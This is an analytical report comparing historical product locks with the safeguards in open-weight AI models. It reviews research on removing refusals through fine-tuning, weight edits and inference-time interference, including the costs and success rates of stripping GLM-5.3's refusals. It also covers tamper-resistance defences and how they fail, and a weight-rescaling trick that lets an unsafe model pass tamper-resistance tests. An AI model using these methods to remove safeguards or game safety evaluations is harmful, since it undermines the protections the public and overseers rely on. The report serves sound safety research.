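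Purdue's lock worked on the new pill itself. Alpert and colleagues, Evans and Lieber, and Zhang and Guth disagree about which drugs people turned to, but none of them found that the new pill reduced total deaths. It may have done more harm over a longer period. In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula found that states with more OxyContin misuse before the change later had larger increases in deaths from cocaine and from fentanyl, a much stronger opioid. They think the new pill helped illegal drug markets to grow.

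### Seven conditions

The cases suggest seven conditions that help a limit last.

- The limit sits outside the user's copy, where the user can't change it.
- Users also need a scarce physical input, and its suppliers check who gets it.
- There are few makers, and the limit applies to all of them.
- Few people want to remove the limit, perhaps because those with harmless reasons have a permitted way to get what they want.
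- Breaking one copy doesn't save anyone work on the next.
- The maker can repair the limit or stop broken copies from working.
- The limit only has to last for a certain time.

The table applies them to the main historical cases. "Partly" covers conditions that held for only some users, products or years.

| Limit | Outside the copy | Scarce input | Applies to all makers | Few want it gone | Separate work for each copy | Repair or revoke | Delay is enough | How long it held |
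|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | no | no | partly | no | no | no | no | 3 years |
| HD-DVD and Blu-ray encryption | no | no | partly | no | no | yes | no | Under a year, then weeks or months per key |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | no | no | no | no | no | partly | yes | 6 months fully, 15 months partly |
| Denuvo game protection | no | no | yes | no | no | partly | yes | From under a day to a year or more |
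| 40-bit export encryption | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | Rivals sold stronger products almost from the start |
| GPS accuracy | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no | Under 5 years |
| Satellite image resolution | yes | yes | partly | no | does not apply | yes | partly | Years, until foreign satellites caught up |
| AI chips for China | partly | yes | partly | no | yes | yes | partly | Partly effective since 2022 |
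| Nuclear warhead locks | partly | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | partly | No publicly known failure since the early 1960s |
| Enriched uranium and plutonium | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | no | Nine nuclear-armed states since 1945 |
| Banknote detection | no | no | partly | yes | no | partly | no | Over 20 years in mainstream products |
| Speed and altitude limits in GPS receivers | no | no | partly | yes | no | no | no | Decades, except for people who build their own |
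| Xbox One | no | no | yes | partly | yes | partly | yes | Over 12 years |
| Crush-resistant OxyContin | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no | No general break, but many users switched drugs |

The number of conditions a limit meets is a poor predictor of how long it lasts. The GPS speed limit fully meets only one and has lasted for decades, while the limit on GPS accuracy met two and lasted less than five years.

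For a lock in the user's own copy, two of the conditions matter most, namely that many people want the lock gone and that others can reuse a break. The locks on DVDs, high-definition discs, Nvidia's cards and Denuvo's games met both conditions, and all four failed. None of the longer-lasting locks met both. Few people wanted to print banknotes or guide missiles, and anyone attacking an Xbox One or an OxyContin pill had to do the work separately each time.

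The ability to repair a lock helped much less than its makers hoped, as the film industry found when it changed the keys on high-definition discs. A repair helps only if people need something new from the maker, such as this year's films, and only until someone breaks the lock again.

A limit can also stay in place on a product and still fail to achieve its purpose. No user ever switched off the error in the GPS signal, but correction stations cancelled it out. Purdue's pill stayed hard to crush, but other drugs took its place. To prevent harm, a limit has to make the harm harder to cause by any route, and that usually depends on things the maker of a single product does not control.

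An open-weight AI model resembles the DVD much more than the warhead, since its copies are identical and the developer can't repair them. Some users also want to remove refusals for harmless reasons, such as a model refusing to answer a legitimate question about medicine. If a developer could satisfy those users another way, as Microsoft did with developer mode, fewer skilled people would have a reason to work on breaking the limits, although someone who wanted to build a weapon would still have a reason to.

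These conditions come from 14 cases whose outcomes were already known, and several entries in the table are debatable. With seven conditions and so few cases, a pattern could easily fit by chance. The explanations behind the two main conditions are better evidence than the number of cases that fit them.

### What the record leaves out

Broken limits get more coverage than limits that hold, so a collection of published cases can badly overstate how often limits fail. Suppose that makers have put 1,000 limits on their products and that users have broken 50 of them. If journalists and researchers write about 80% of the broken limits but only 2% of the others, they will describe 40 broken limits and 19 intact ones. About two thirds of the published cases would be failures, even though users broke only 5% of the limits.

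Nobody has a full list of capability caps, so the share that last is unknown. Many caps are mundane, such as a speed limiter on a delivery van or a disabled menu in a cheap office program, and the owners of these products may never think of removing them. The saying that every lock eventually gets broken is based mostly on films, games and consoles, which attract people who enjoy breaking locks.

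The record can also make limits look stronger than they are. A limit that looks strong may never have faced a serious attack, as with the warhead locks. One that has held so far may fail next year. A table compiled in 2025 would have listed the Xbox One as unbroken. Secret breaks don't appear in the record, and a government that found a way around another country's safeguards would have good reason to keep it secret.

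The claim that caps rarely survive copying is therefore too broad if it is about all caps. It is much better supported for locks on identical copies that large numbers of people hold and many of them want to open. Every such lock in the table failed, most within three years. Selective reporting might have hidden exceptions, so it would be worth looking for a popular product whose lock held for a decade under those conditions. The Xbox One comes closest, but attackers could not reuse a break on it as easily.

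People also have a long history of deciding not to build technologies. States have started or considered more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons that would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb with the force of ten billion tons of TNT, but nobody built it. In England, investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries, apparently because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

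Cases like these are easy to miss because an abandoned project leaves little behind except some old plans. They are also hard to interpret. A government may cancel a weapon because it would never have worked, because it is too expensive, because two departments are fighting over it, or because it frightens the people in charge. Afterwards, people tend to assume that it would never have worked. Only some of these decisions are evidence that governments can hold back a technology because it is dangerous.

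Scientists have sometimes paused their own work too. In 1974 a group of American researchers called for a pause in some genetic engineering experiments until the field had agreed on safety rules. In January 2012 flu researchers stopped work on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but waited about a year. Such pauses are easiest when a few laboratories do nearly all the work. They bind only those who agree to them, and Soviet scientists continued with genetic engineering during the 1974 pause.

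This record is a reason to doubt that every powerful technology inevitably gets built. It is weaker evidence that AI can be limited, because many of the abandoned projects would have needed years of funding before producing anything useful, and often a single institution could cancel them. AI developers can sell each new model, and if one company stops, its competitors may continue.

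## How easily do a model's trained refusals come off?

Refusal training is stored in a model's weights, so everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets it. But it has the same two weaknesses that defeated copy protection on films and games: many people want to remove it, and anyone who does can share the result. How long the protection lasts therefore depends on how hard it is to remove the first time.

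### Why refusal training is a lock

A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, so it can already answer many of the requests its developer wants it to decline when refusal training starts. The developer then trains it on examples of such requests, rewarding refusals until they become the likely response. For this to work, the model only has to recognise a kind of request and respond to it differently; it doesn't have to lose any knowledge.

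Experiments on removing refusals show that refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in a model's weights. In one early study, described below, ten training examples were enough to make a model answer most of 330 harmful requests on many subjects. Ten examples can't teach a model that much, so it must have been able to answer already.

A small change is enough to remove a model's refusals because deciding whether to refuse is much simpler than knowing the answer. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) describes a 2024 study by AI researcher Andrew Arditi and his colleagues. They found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused. When they removed that part's influence, models became much more willing to answer. Knowledge seems to be spread much more widely through the weights, so removing the refusals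 does little damage to the rest of the model.

A developer who has used a modest amount of fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse should expect that a modest amount can also teach it to stop refusing.

### Two early demonstrations

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, on ten harmful examples. This cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service and raised the share of test requests that got a harmful answer from 1.8% to 88.8%. The share rose somewhat less for a small version of Meta's Llama 2, from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with a hundred.

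A closed model can also lose its refusals if its developer lets customers fine-tune it, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5, whose weights it never released. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect customers' training examples and shut down a fine-tuned model that turns out to be unsafe. Meta could do neither once people had downloaded Llama 2.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights, using one graphics processor and less than $200. The fine-tuned model refused only about 1% of harmful requests and did about as well as the original on general tests.

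These early results come from models that are not advanced by today's standards, and developers have since changed how they train refusals. Later researchers have had to establish whether newer refusals are harder to remove.

### TamperBench

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards resist tampering, but they tested them with different attacks and measures, so the results were hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same set of tests on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with at most 8 billion weights. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences against tampering.

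The tests covered nine kinds of tampering. Two imitated a developer who fine-tunes a model on harmless material. Six trained the model on harmful material. The last disturbed the model's internal calculations while it was running, without changing its weights.

Tampering can fail just because someone chose poor settings, for example by training for too long. Hossain and colleagues therefore used an automated search to try 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering, for a total of 7,560 trials over 189 pairings. They considered only trials in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, so a model that started at 50% had to keep at least 45%. From those, they kept the trial for each pairing that produced the most harmful answers.

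They graded harmfulness from 0 to 1 with a measure called StrongREJECT. In the rubric that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) devised for it in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, the score of a single answer is

(1 − r) × (s + c) / 2

where r is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't, s is how specific the answer is, and c is how convincing it is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0. A fully convincing answer that is only half as specific as it could be scores 0.75.

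After the most effective tampering, all 21 models scored above 0.74, including the five with added defences. No single answer can score more than 1, so a model averaging 0.74 must have answered at least roughly three quarters of the harmful requests. The models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

An attacker wouldn't need to know which method works best, because the six kinds of harmful training scored similarly, between 0.76 and 0.84 when averaged over all the models. The worst-case figures partly reflect luck, since each is the attacker's best result from up to 360 trials on one model. But someone with their own copy of the weights can also run 360 trials and keep the best result.

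These scores are better evidence of a model's willingness to answer than of how dangerous its answers are. StrongREJECT rewards answers that sound right, and a small model can give a specific, convincing answer that is wrong. The scores also depend on the model's ability. After tampering, the Llama 3 models that Meta had trained to follow instructions scored higher than the versions without that training. Both refused about equally often, so the difference seems to come from better answers.

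All 21 models are also far smaller than the leading ones. Hossain and colleagues ran a few preliminary tests on two larger models. After harmful training on only 64 examples, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86, against 0.81 for one with 8 billion, and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the smaller Llama. Of the two larger models, they tried a second kind of harmful training only on the Qwen, which reached 0.88, against 0.89 for the smaller Qwen. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that refusals are harder to remove from larger models.

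### Harmless fine-tuning and careless tampering

People can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. One likely reason is that the dataset rewards the model for following every instruction. Another is that a model can lose a behavior that is missing from its new training data.

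TamperBench found the same problem in newer models. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights averaged 0.35 on the harmfulness scale after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. The search picked the most damaging settings even for harmless fine-tuning, so an ordinary developer would probably see a smaller effect.

Accidental damage matters because adapting open-weight models is one of the main reasons to have them. Bengio and colleagues mention fine-tuning for legal drafting, medical notes and languages that the big developers neglect. A hospital that tests its adapted model only on medical notes could weaken the model's refusals without ever finding out.

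Careless tampering can also ruin a model's abilities. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the 10% limit and looked only for the most harmful answers, one Qwen model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. Guessing gets about one question in ten right on that test. The damaged model would agree to almost anything but be little help with it. This offers only a little protection against clumsy attackers, because they can test the model, see the damage and try again with other settings, or download a version made by someone more careful.

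### GLM-5.3 with and without its refusals

In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had evaluated the previous model in July, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model's performance on safeguards and security mixed.

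Z.ai said it had given the new model several layers of protection. Baptista and Chen list systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. People who run their own copy can leave out the first two, but the refusal training comes with the weights.

Anthropic, an American developer of closed models, tested how well that training held. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) breaks these figures down by type of attack, with 50 attempts at each variant.

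| What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | GLM-5.3 complied | Same attack on Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a false reason for the request | Only the ability to send messages | 64% | Claude refused |
| Interferes with the model while it runs | Control over how the model runs | 92% | Anthropic's service doesn't allow it |
| Changes the weights | A copy of the weights | 100% | Outsiders don't have the weights |

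Only the first row compares the two models' trained refusals, and Claude's were clearly better. In the other two rows, Claude was safe because attackers couldn't get at it. Anthropic's results therefore don't show that Claude's refusals would survive if someone stole its weights, and nothing in TamperBench suggests that they would.

Before Anthropic changed the weights, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Afterwards it refused between 2% and 12%, and it did no worse on science questions. (The 100% in the table comes from a separate test, in which the model refused none of fifty attempts. That result is consistent with a true refusal rate of 2% or 3%.) The work took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200.

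Lermen and colleagues had spent less than $200 three years earlier, but the $4,400 for GLM-5.3 probably reflects the model's size rather than refusals that are harder to remove. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware. Even $4,400 is very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that, according to Bengio and colleagues, a leading model costs to train. Most people who wanted a version without refusals didn't have to pay that, because modified copies were online within days of the release.

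GLM-5.3's refusals were meant to block access to considerable hacking ability. The model built a complete working attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. CAISI, however, found GLM-5.3 clearly weaker than the best American models. On the same benchmark, it gave GLM-5.3 61.1% and the best American model 100%. Unlike Anthropic, CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success.

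Vonk points out that Anthropic gains commercially when people distrust a cheap open competitor. Its statement that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" is also harsh, given that the model refused nine out of ten harmful requests. Vonk says Z.ai may well have spent its two weeks building in real refusals that turned out to be removable. Other evidence supports Anthropic's measurements. The publisher of a stripped version of GLM-5.3 claimed that it refused 7.5% of harmful requests, which is within Anthropic's range, and the TamperBench results suggest a similar outcome.

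### Who wants a model without refusals?

In July 2026, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Stokel-Walker, who reported the figure in November, found that many were still there. The figure is at best a rough guide, because uploaders choose the tags, one original can have many modified versions, and a count of models doesn't measure how many people use them or what for.

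Bengio and colleagues observe that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, and worry mainly about a few highly motivated people. This common reassurance is weaker once a skilled person has published a model with its safeguards removed, because others can then use it without that skill. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made a similar point to Stokel-Walker. He accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought that offering such models to everyone went further. He called these models "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

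Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. The site has removed one version of GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised for cyberattacks, but it has left similar versions up.

The people who make and use these models have a serious case. Security staff may need a working attack to prove that a flaw is real, and a model that refuses to write one doesn't help them fix it. According to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, even Woodward grants that unrestricted models are effective tools for professionals who investigate vulnerabilities. The developer of one program for removing refusals says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, and describes a model without refusals as just a machine that answers questions.

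Z.ai argues more broadly for open access to hacking ability. It wants small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software to have the same tools as the partners of a few large companies. Users of an open-weight model can also keep sensitive material on their own machines, such as details of a newly found, unrepaired flaw in a client's network.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, replies that the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, and that whoever releases such a model gives up control over it. Nobody has measured how much of the use is legitimate, and the developer of a removal program isn't a neutral source. Even a large legitimate majority wouldn't settle the matter. If 100,000 people used models with their refusals removed and 99% of them had good intentions, that would still leave a thousand who didn't.

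Developers can also give defenders access to a model without giving it to everyone. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This resembles Microsoft's developer mode for the Xbox One. But Z.ai's complaint is fair to the extent that Anthropic chose who took part, and a two-person security firm or an unpaid maintainer may never be invited.

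Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove refusals, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". He would like a middle ground between models that their developers control completely and models with almost no limits, and wants researchers to study how users could customise a model without removing nearly all its safeguards. That might satisfy many people who have harmless reasons for changing a model's safeguards, but it wouldn't stop someone with the weights from removing more of them.

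The case for models with their refusals removed is much stronger for some abilities than for others. A programmer who learns how an attack on a browser works can often repair the browser, so the same answer helps both attackers and defenders. Detailed instructions for making a virus deadlier don't provide a vaccine against it, and very few people need them for their work.

Bengio and colleagues add that open-weight models can also put closed models at risk. Attackers can privately search an open-weight model for weaknesses that a similar closed model may share, without the closed model's developer noticing.

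A developer who expects others to remove a model's refusals can at least test beforehand what the model could do without them. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them for harmful purposes and reported that even these versions stayed below the level of ability it classes as high risk.

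## Can a limit be built into a model so deeply that it stays?

Refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge a model refuses to share is still in its weights. Researchers have tried to build more lasting limits by training models to withstand attempts to remove their safeguards, by erasing dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it, and by keeping that knowledge out of the training data. Keeping it out of the training data has worked best so far, although a paper from October 2026 casts doubt on how researchers measured the strength of this method.

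### Training against simulated removal

Models are trained in steps, each using a small batch of examples. A few dozen steps of harmful fine-tuning are usually enough to undo ordinary safety training, so several groups have tried to build models whose limits take more steps to remove.

One of the best-known methods is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). It begins with an ordinary safeguard that suppresses dangerous knowledge. The program then attacks a copy of the model by fine-tuning it for 64 steps, checks how well the safeguard held, and adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would achieve less. To suppress knowledge of dangerous biology, the researchers repeated this cycle 750 times with several kinds of attack. The training tries to make the following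 sum as small as possible:

a × (success of the simulated attacks) + b × (damage to the model's other abilities)

The numbers a and b set how much each aim counts. With b fixed at 1, raising a from 1 to 4 lowered the model's post-attack score on dangerous biology from 39.9% to 35.2%. It also lowered the general knowledge score from 62.5% to 54.7%.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology. Random guessing would score 25%. They averaged the scores after attack over 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long.

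| Safeguard | Dangerous biology, before attack | Dangerous biology, after attack | General knowledge, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| LLMU, an unlearning method | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR kept most of the dangerous knowledge suppressed, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by nearly 13 points. It was less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against a model with ordinary refusal training.

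Xiangyu Qi, who had led the early study of fine-tuning GPT-3.5, and his colleagues soon found a weakness in TAR. When they ran 1,000-step attacks with the training examples in different orders, the protection held better in some runs than in others. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced their own steadier results to a software fault. A program they used had failed to reshuffle the examples as instructed, so their test attacks used only orders already used in training the defence. After they fixed the fault, the protection was consistent for 500 steps but unpredictable by 1,000.

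The same thing has happened to other defences. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe that papers introducing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, whereas outside testers have found that the best defences last for only several hundred training steps. The different units explain part of the gap, since each step usually covers several examples. At 16 examples per step, 8,000 examples make 500 steps, but 30,000 make nearly 1,900, so the units can't explain the whole gap.

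TamperBench, the set of tests that found all of 21 models easy to tamper with, included a TAR model. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model scored only about 18% on general knowledge before any attack, compared with 45% for the same model without TAR. About 8 points of the difference came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

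Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven published defences and applied each to three models. None withstood a full-strength attack. Some did better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps on data with only 2% harmful examples. With one defence tuned for this weak attack, a Qwen model's harmfulness score after the attack was 0.07 instead of 0.56. That could help a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents without noticing that a few are harmful.

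A developer must choose a defence before releasing a model, but an attacker can decide afterwards how long to train. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences and found that each assumes a limited attacker, such as one who trains briefly or changes the weights only a little. Some are meant to stop harmful training from working. Others let it work but are meant to make the model lose its general abilities in the process, leaving the attacker with a model that complies with harmful requests but is useless.

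Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defenses on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights by continuing to train them. Each attack went through 9,000 harmful examples three times, for a total of 3,375 steps. All 72 attacks on defended models left the model more harmful than it was at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.37 on the same scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1, with the fastest training setting, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

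Some defences did limit the attack or cause it to damage the model's general ability. A defence called VAA kept one model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, although the defence had already removed a good deal of that model's general ability before the attack began. On another model, the attack only partly overcame VAA, and general ability fell from 46% to 26%. In other cases the attack had no such drawback. A Llama 2 model with a defence called Vaccine became much more harmful while its general ability improved, presumably because the attack also undid damage that the defence had caused. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, so chance may have affected individual results, but it is unlikely to explain 72 out of 72.

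Newer defences simulate stronger attacks during training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that one of them, PATCHER, keeps its lead over older methods as harmful fine-tuning continues. The paper also tests attacks designed specifically for PATCHER. This is good practice, but TAR's developers had also tested their method extensively, and outsiders still found a problem.

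Defences built to resist fine-tuning may not stop other attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that well-known attacks without fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Unlearning

If a model didn't have the dangerous knowledge, nobody would gain much by removing its refusals. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge from a finished model, and in ordinary tests it seems to succeed. The unlearning method RMU, for example, lowered the Llama 3 model's score on dangerous biology from 70.5% to 31.2%, not far above guessing, while lowering its general knowledge score by less than two points.

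But fine-tuning brought the RMU model back to 64.9%, restoring about 86% of what it had supposedly lost. In one attack on the LLMU model, the knowledge started to return in fewer than 20 steps.

One explanation is that unlearning has the same weakness as refusal training. It rewards a model only for no longer showing its knowledge, and a small change that blocks the usual route from question to answer is enough to earn the reward. Fine-tuning then only has to reverse that change, so unlearning usually blocks access to knowledge without removing it.

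*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for this explanation. The researchers used circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own internal signals when it meets dangerous material. They then fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology, and the protection quickly stopped working. The articles couldn't have taught the model the dangerous facts, so it must still have had them. An attacker could therefore remove this protection without finding any dangerous text.

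Casper and colleagues suggest that unlearning might go deeper if developers ran it for much longer or during initial training. They also acknowledge that there may be a fundamental limit to how thoroughly later training can remove what a model has already learned.

### Leaving the material out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by never teaching their models the dangerous material. Few academic groups can test this properly, because training a language model from scratch is expensive. O'Brien's group trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the text and the others on filtered versions of it.

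To build the filter, the researchers had an existing AI model pick out key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on biology relevant to weapons. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about one in twelve. The strong version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents. In the last part of training, a weaker version passed them to a small language model trained to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology, and kept those the model cleared. Even with this extra check, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

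Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% on the standard test of dangerous biology, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other AI models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than guessing on a harder version of the test, in which they had to judge each answer separately without seeing the others. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple choice. The researchers found no loss of ability in subjects other than biology.

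The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. They trained them on the 24,453 documents twice, which took 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, longer than any comparable attack the researchers could find in earlier work. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text, which had ruined circuit breaking, made no difference to the filtered models.

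O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the dangerous documents to include errors, then added the results to the training data. This hardly slowed the attacks, and it often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

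The study has limits, most of which O'Brien and colleagues state themselves. Their models were small and weaker than others of their size. They tested knowledge with exam questions, which don't show whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. The filter also removed a lot of harmless biology. An attack they didn't think of might have worked better, so their result shows only that the attacks they tried failed.

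Ten thousand steps is also not much of an obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Anthropic paid roughly $2 an hour per processor when it removed GLM-5.3's refusals, and at that rate the attack would cost about $70. A larger model would cost more to attack, but as O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

They think good training data would be harder to get. The test questions and documents they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and those were fairly harmless stand-ins. Someone teaching a model real weapons work would need experts to write or select the material, and would have trouble finding willing ones.

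Only one person has to undo the limit, because one altered copy can reach a large number of users, as Concordia AI and Z.ai warn in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Filtering a model's training data makes the limit much harder to undo than training the model to refuse does, but it doesn't make the altered copy any harder to download.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Filtering out toxic language hasn't made models reliably safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or agree to a harmful request, whereas exact scientific facts appear in only a small share of documents. That fits most of the evidence, but Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which filtering worked poorly on a narrow scientific topic, and another in which it made little difference to OpenAI's gpt-oss.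 Developers seldom say how much they filtered, so it is hard to tell why.

Filtering training data may be particularly ill-suited to hacking, because a model trained without any text about software flaws would be of little use to defenders. Casper and colleagues don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need much stricter filters.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

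Users can get around both unlearning and filtering by giving the model the missing information. They can paste a scientific paper into the prompt or connect the model to a search engine, and the model can answer from that material even if its weights contain no trace of that knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking made the models do badly even with the summary, so the two safeguards complemented each other. But fine-tuning can still undo circuit breaking, and no model they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt.

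It is unclear how much this helps an attacker. As O'Brien and colleagues note, someone who already has the right paper can read it, so the model may add little. But a model might explain a paper to someone who couldn't follow it, or combine findings from fifty papers. Human experts are better than novices at finding and judging sources in their field, and the same may be true of AI models. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant for a weapons maker, even with a search engine. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this on large models.

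### Recovery time and what it proves

The main evidence for filtering is how many steps the models withstood. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) asked what can be proved from such a number in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.

They studied a model's recovery time, the number of training steps until its harmful performance returns. In symbols, if L(t) is the model's average error on the attacker's examples after t steps, and ε is the error at which the attacker would be satisfied, then

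recovery time = the smallest t for which L(t) ≤ ε

A long recovery time may mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the model learns slowly. Even two models that behave in exactly the same way can learn at very different speeds.

Two models can give identical answers but learn at different speeds. Suppose a model has only two weights and multiplies its input by the first and then by the second. The output equals the input if both weights are 1, and also if they are 10 and 0.1, so no test of the answers could tell these two models apart. In training, however, the effect of a small change to one weight is multiplied by the other weight, and the usual training method moves each weight in proportion to that effect. For the same small step, the change in output is proportional to 1² + 1² = 2 in the first model and to 10² + 0.1² = 100.01 in the second, so the second model learns about fifty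 times as fast.

Large language models contain many pairs of weights that work like this. Somebody who has the weights can make some larger and others smaller so that every answer stays the same but the model responds differently to training. Doing so requires no extra data and hardly any computing.

Rosati and colleagues also show that a model can have no information about a task and still learn it in one training step. Their example model has a single weight, set to zero, so its output is always zero and carries no information about the task. One training step moves the weight to exactly the right value. Removing information about a task therefore doesn't necessarily make it harder to learn.

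They then rescaled the Deep Ignorance models. They fine-tuned the strongly filtered model and the unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology for 293 steps, with three runs per version. The table gives average scores, and the last column gives the median number of steps a model took to get 60% of its training questions right.

| Model | Score on training questions | Score on new questions | Steps to reach 60% in training |
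|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, rescaling removed the filtered model's apparent resistance. It also made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the dangerous material and rescaling didn't change its answers. A developer could use this trick to make an unsafe model pass a test of tamper resistance.

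Rosati and colleagues' numbers don't fully support their conclusion that the resistance found in Deep Ignorance is simply a product of how the researchers happened to scale the weights. A model can do well on training questions by memorising them, so the new questions are a better measure of what it has learned. On those, rescaling reduced the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from about 15 points to 6. There were three runs of each version, and scores varied by several points between runs, so it is hard to say whether the remaining gap is real. The comparison also favours the filtered model, because it was adjusted for speed and the unfiltered model was not.

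The two studies also used different attacks. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on scientific documents for 10,000 steps, while Rosati and colleagues trained theirs on exam questions for 293 steps. Nobody has yet shown how rescaling would affect the longer attack. The effect of rescaling depends on the training method, and the mathematical result covers only the simplest method.

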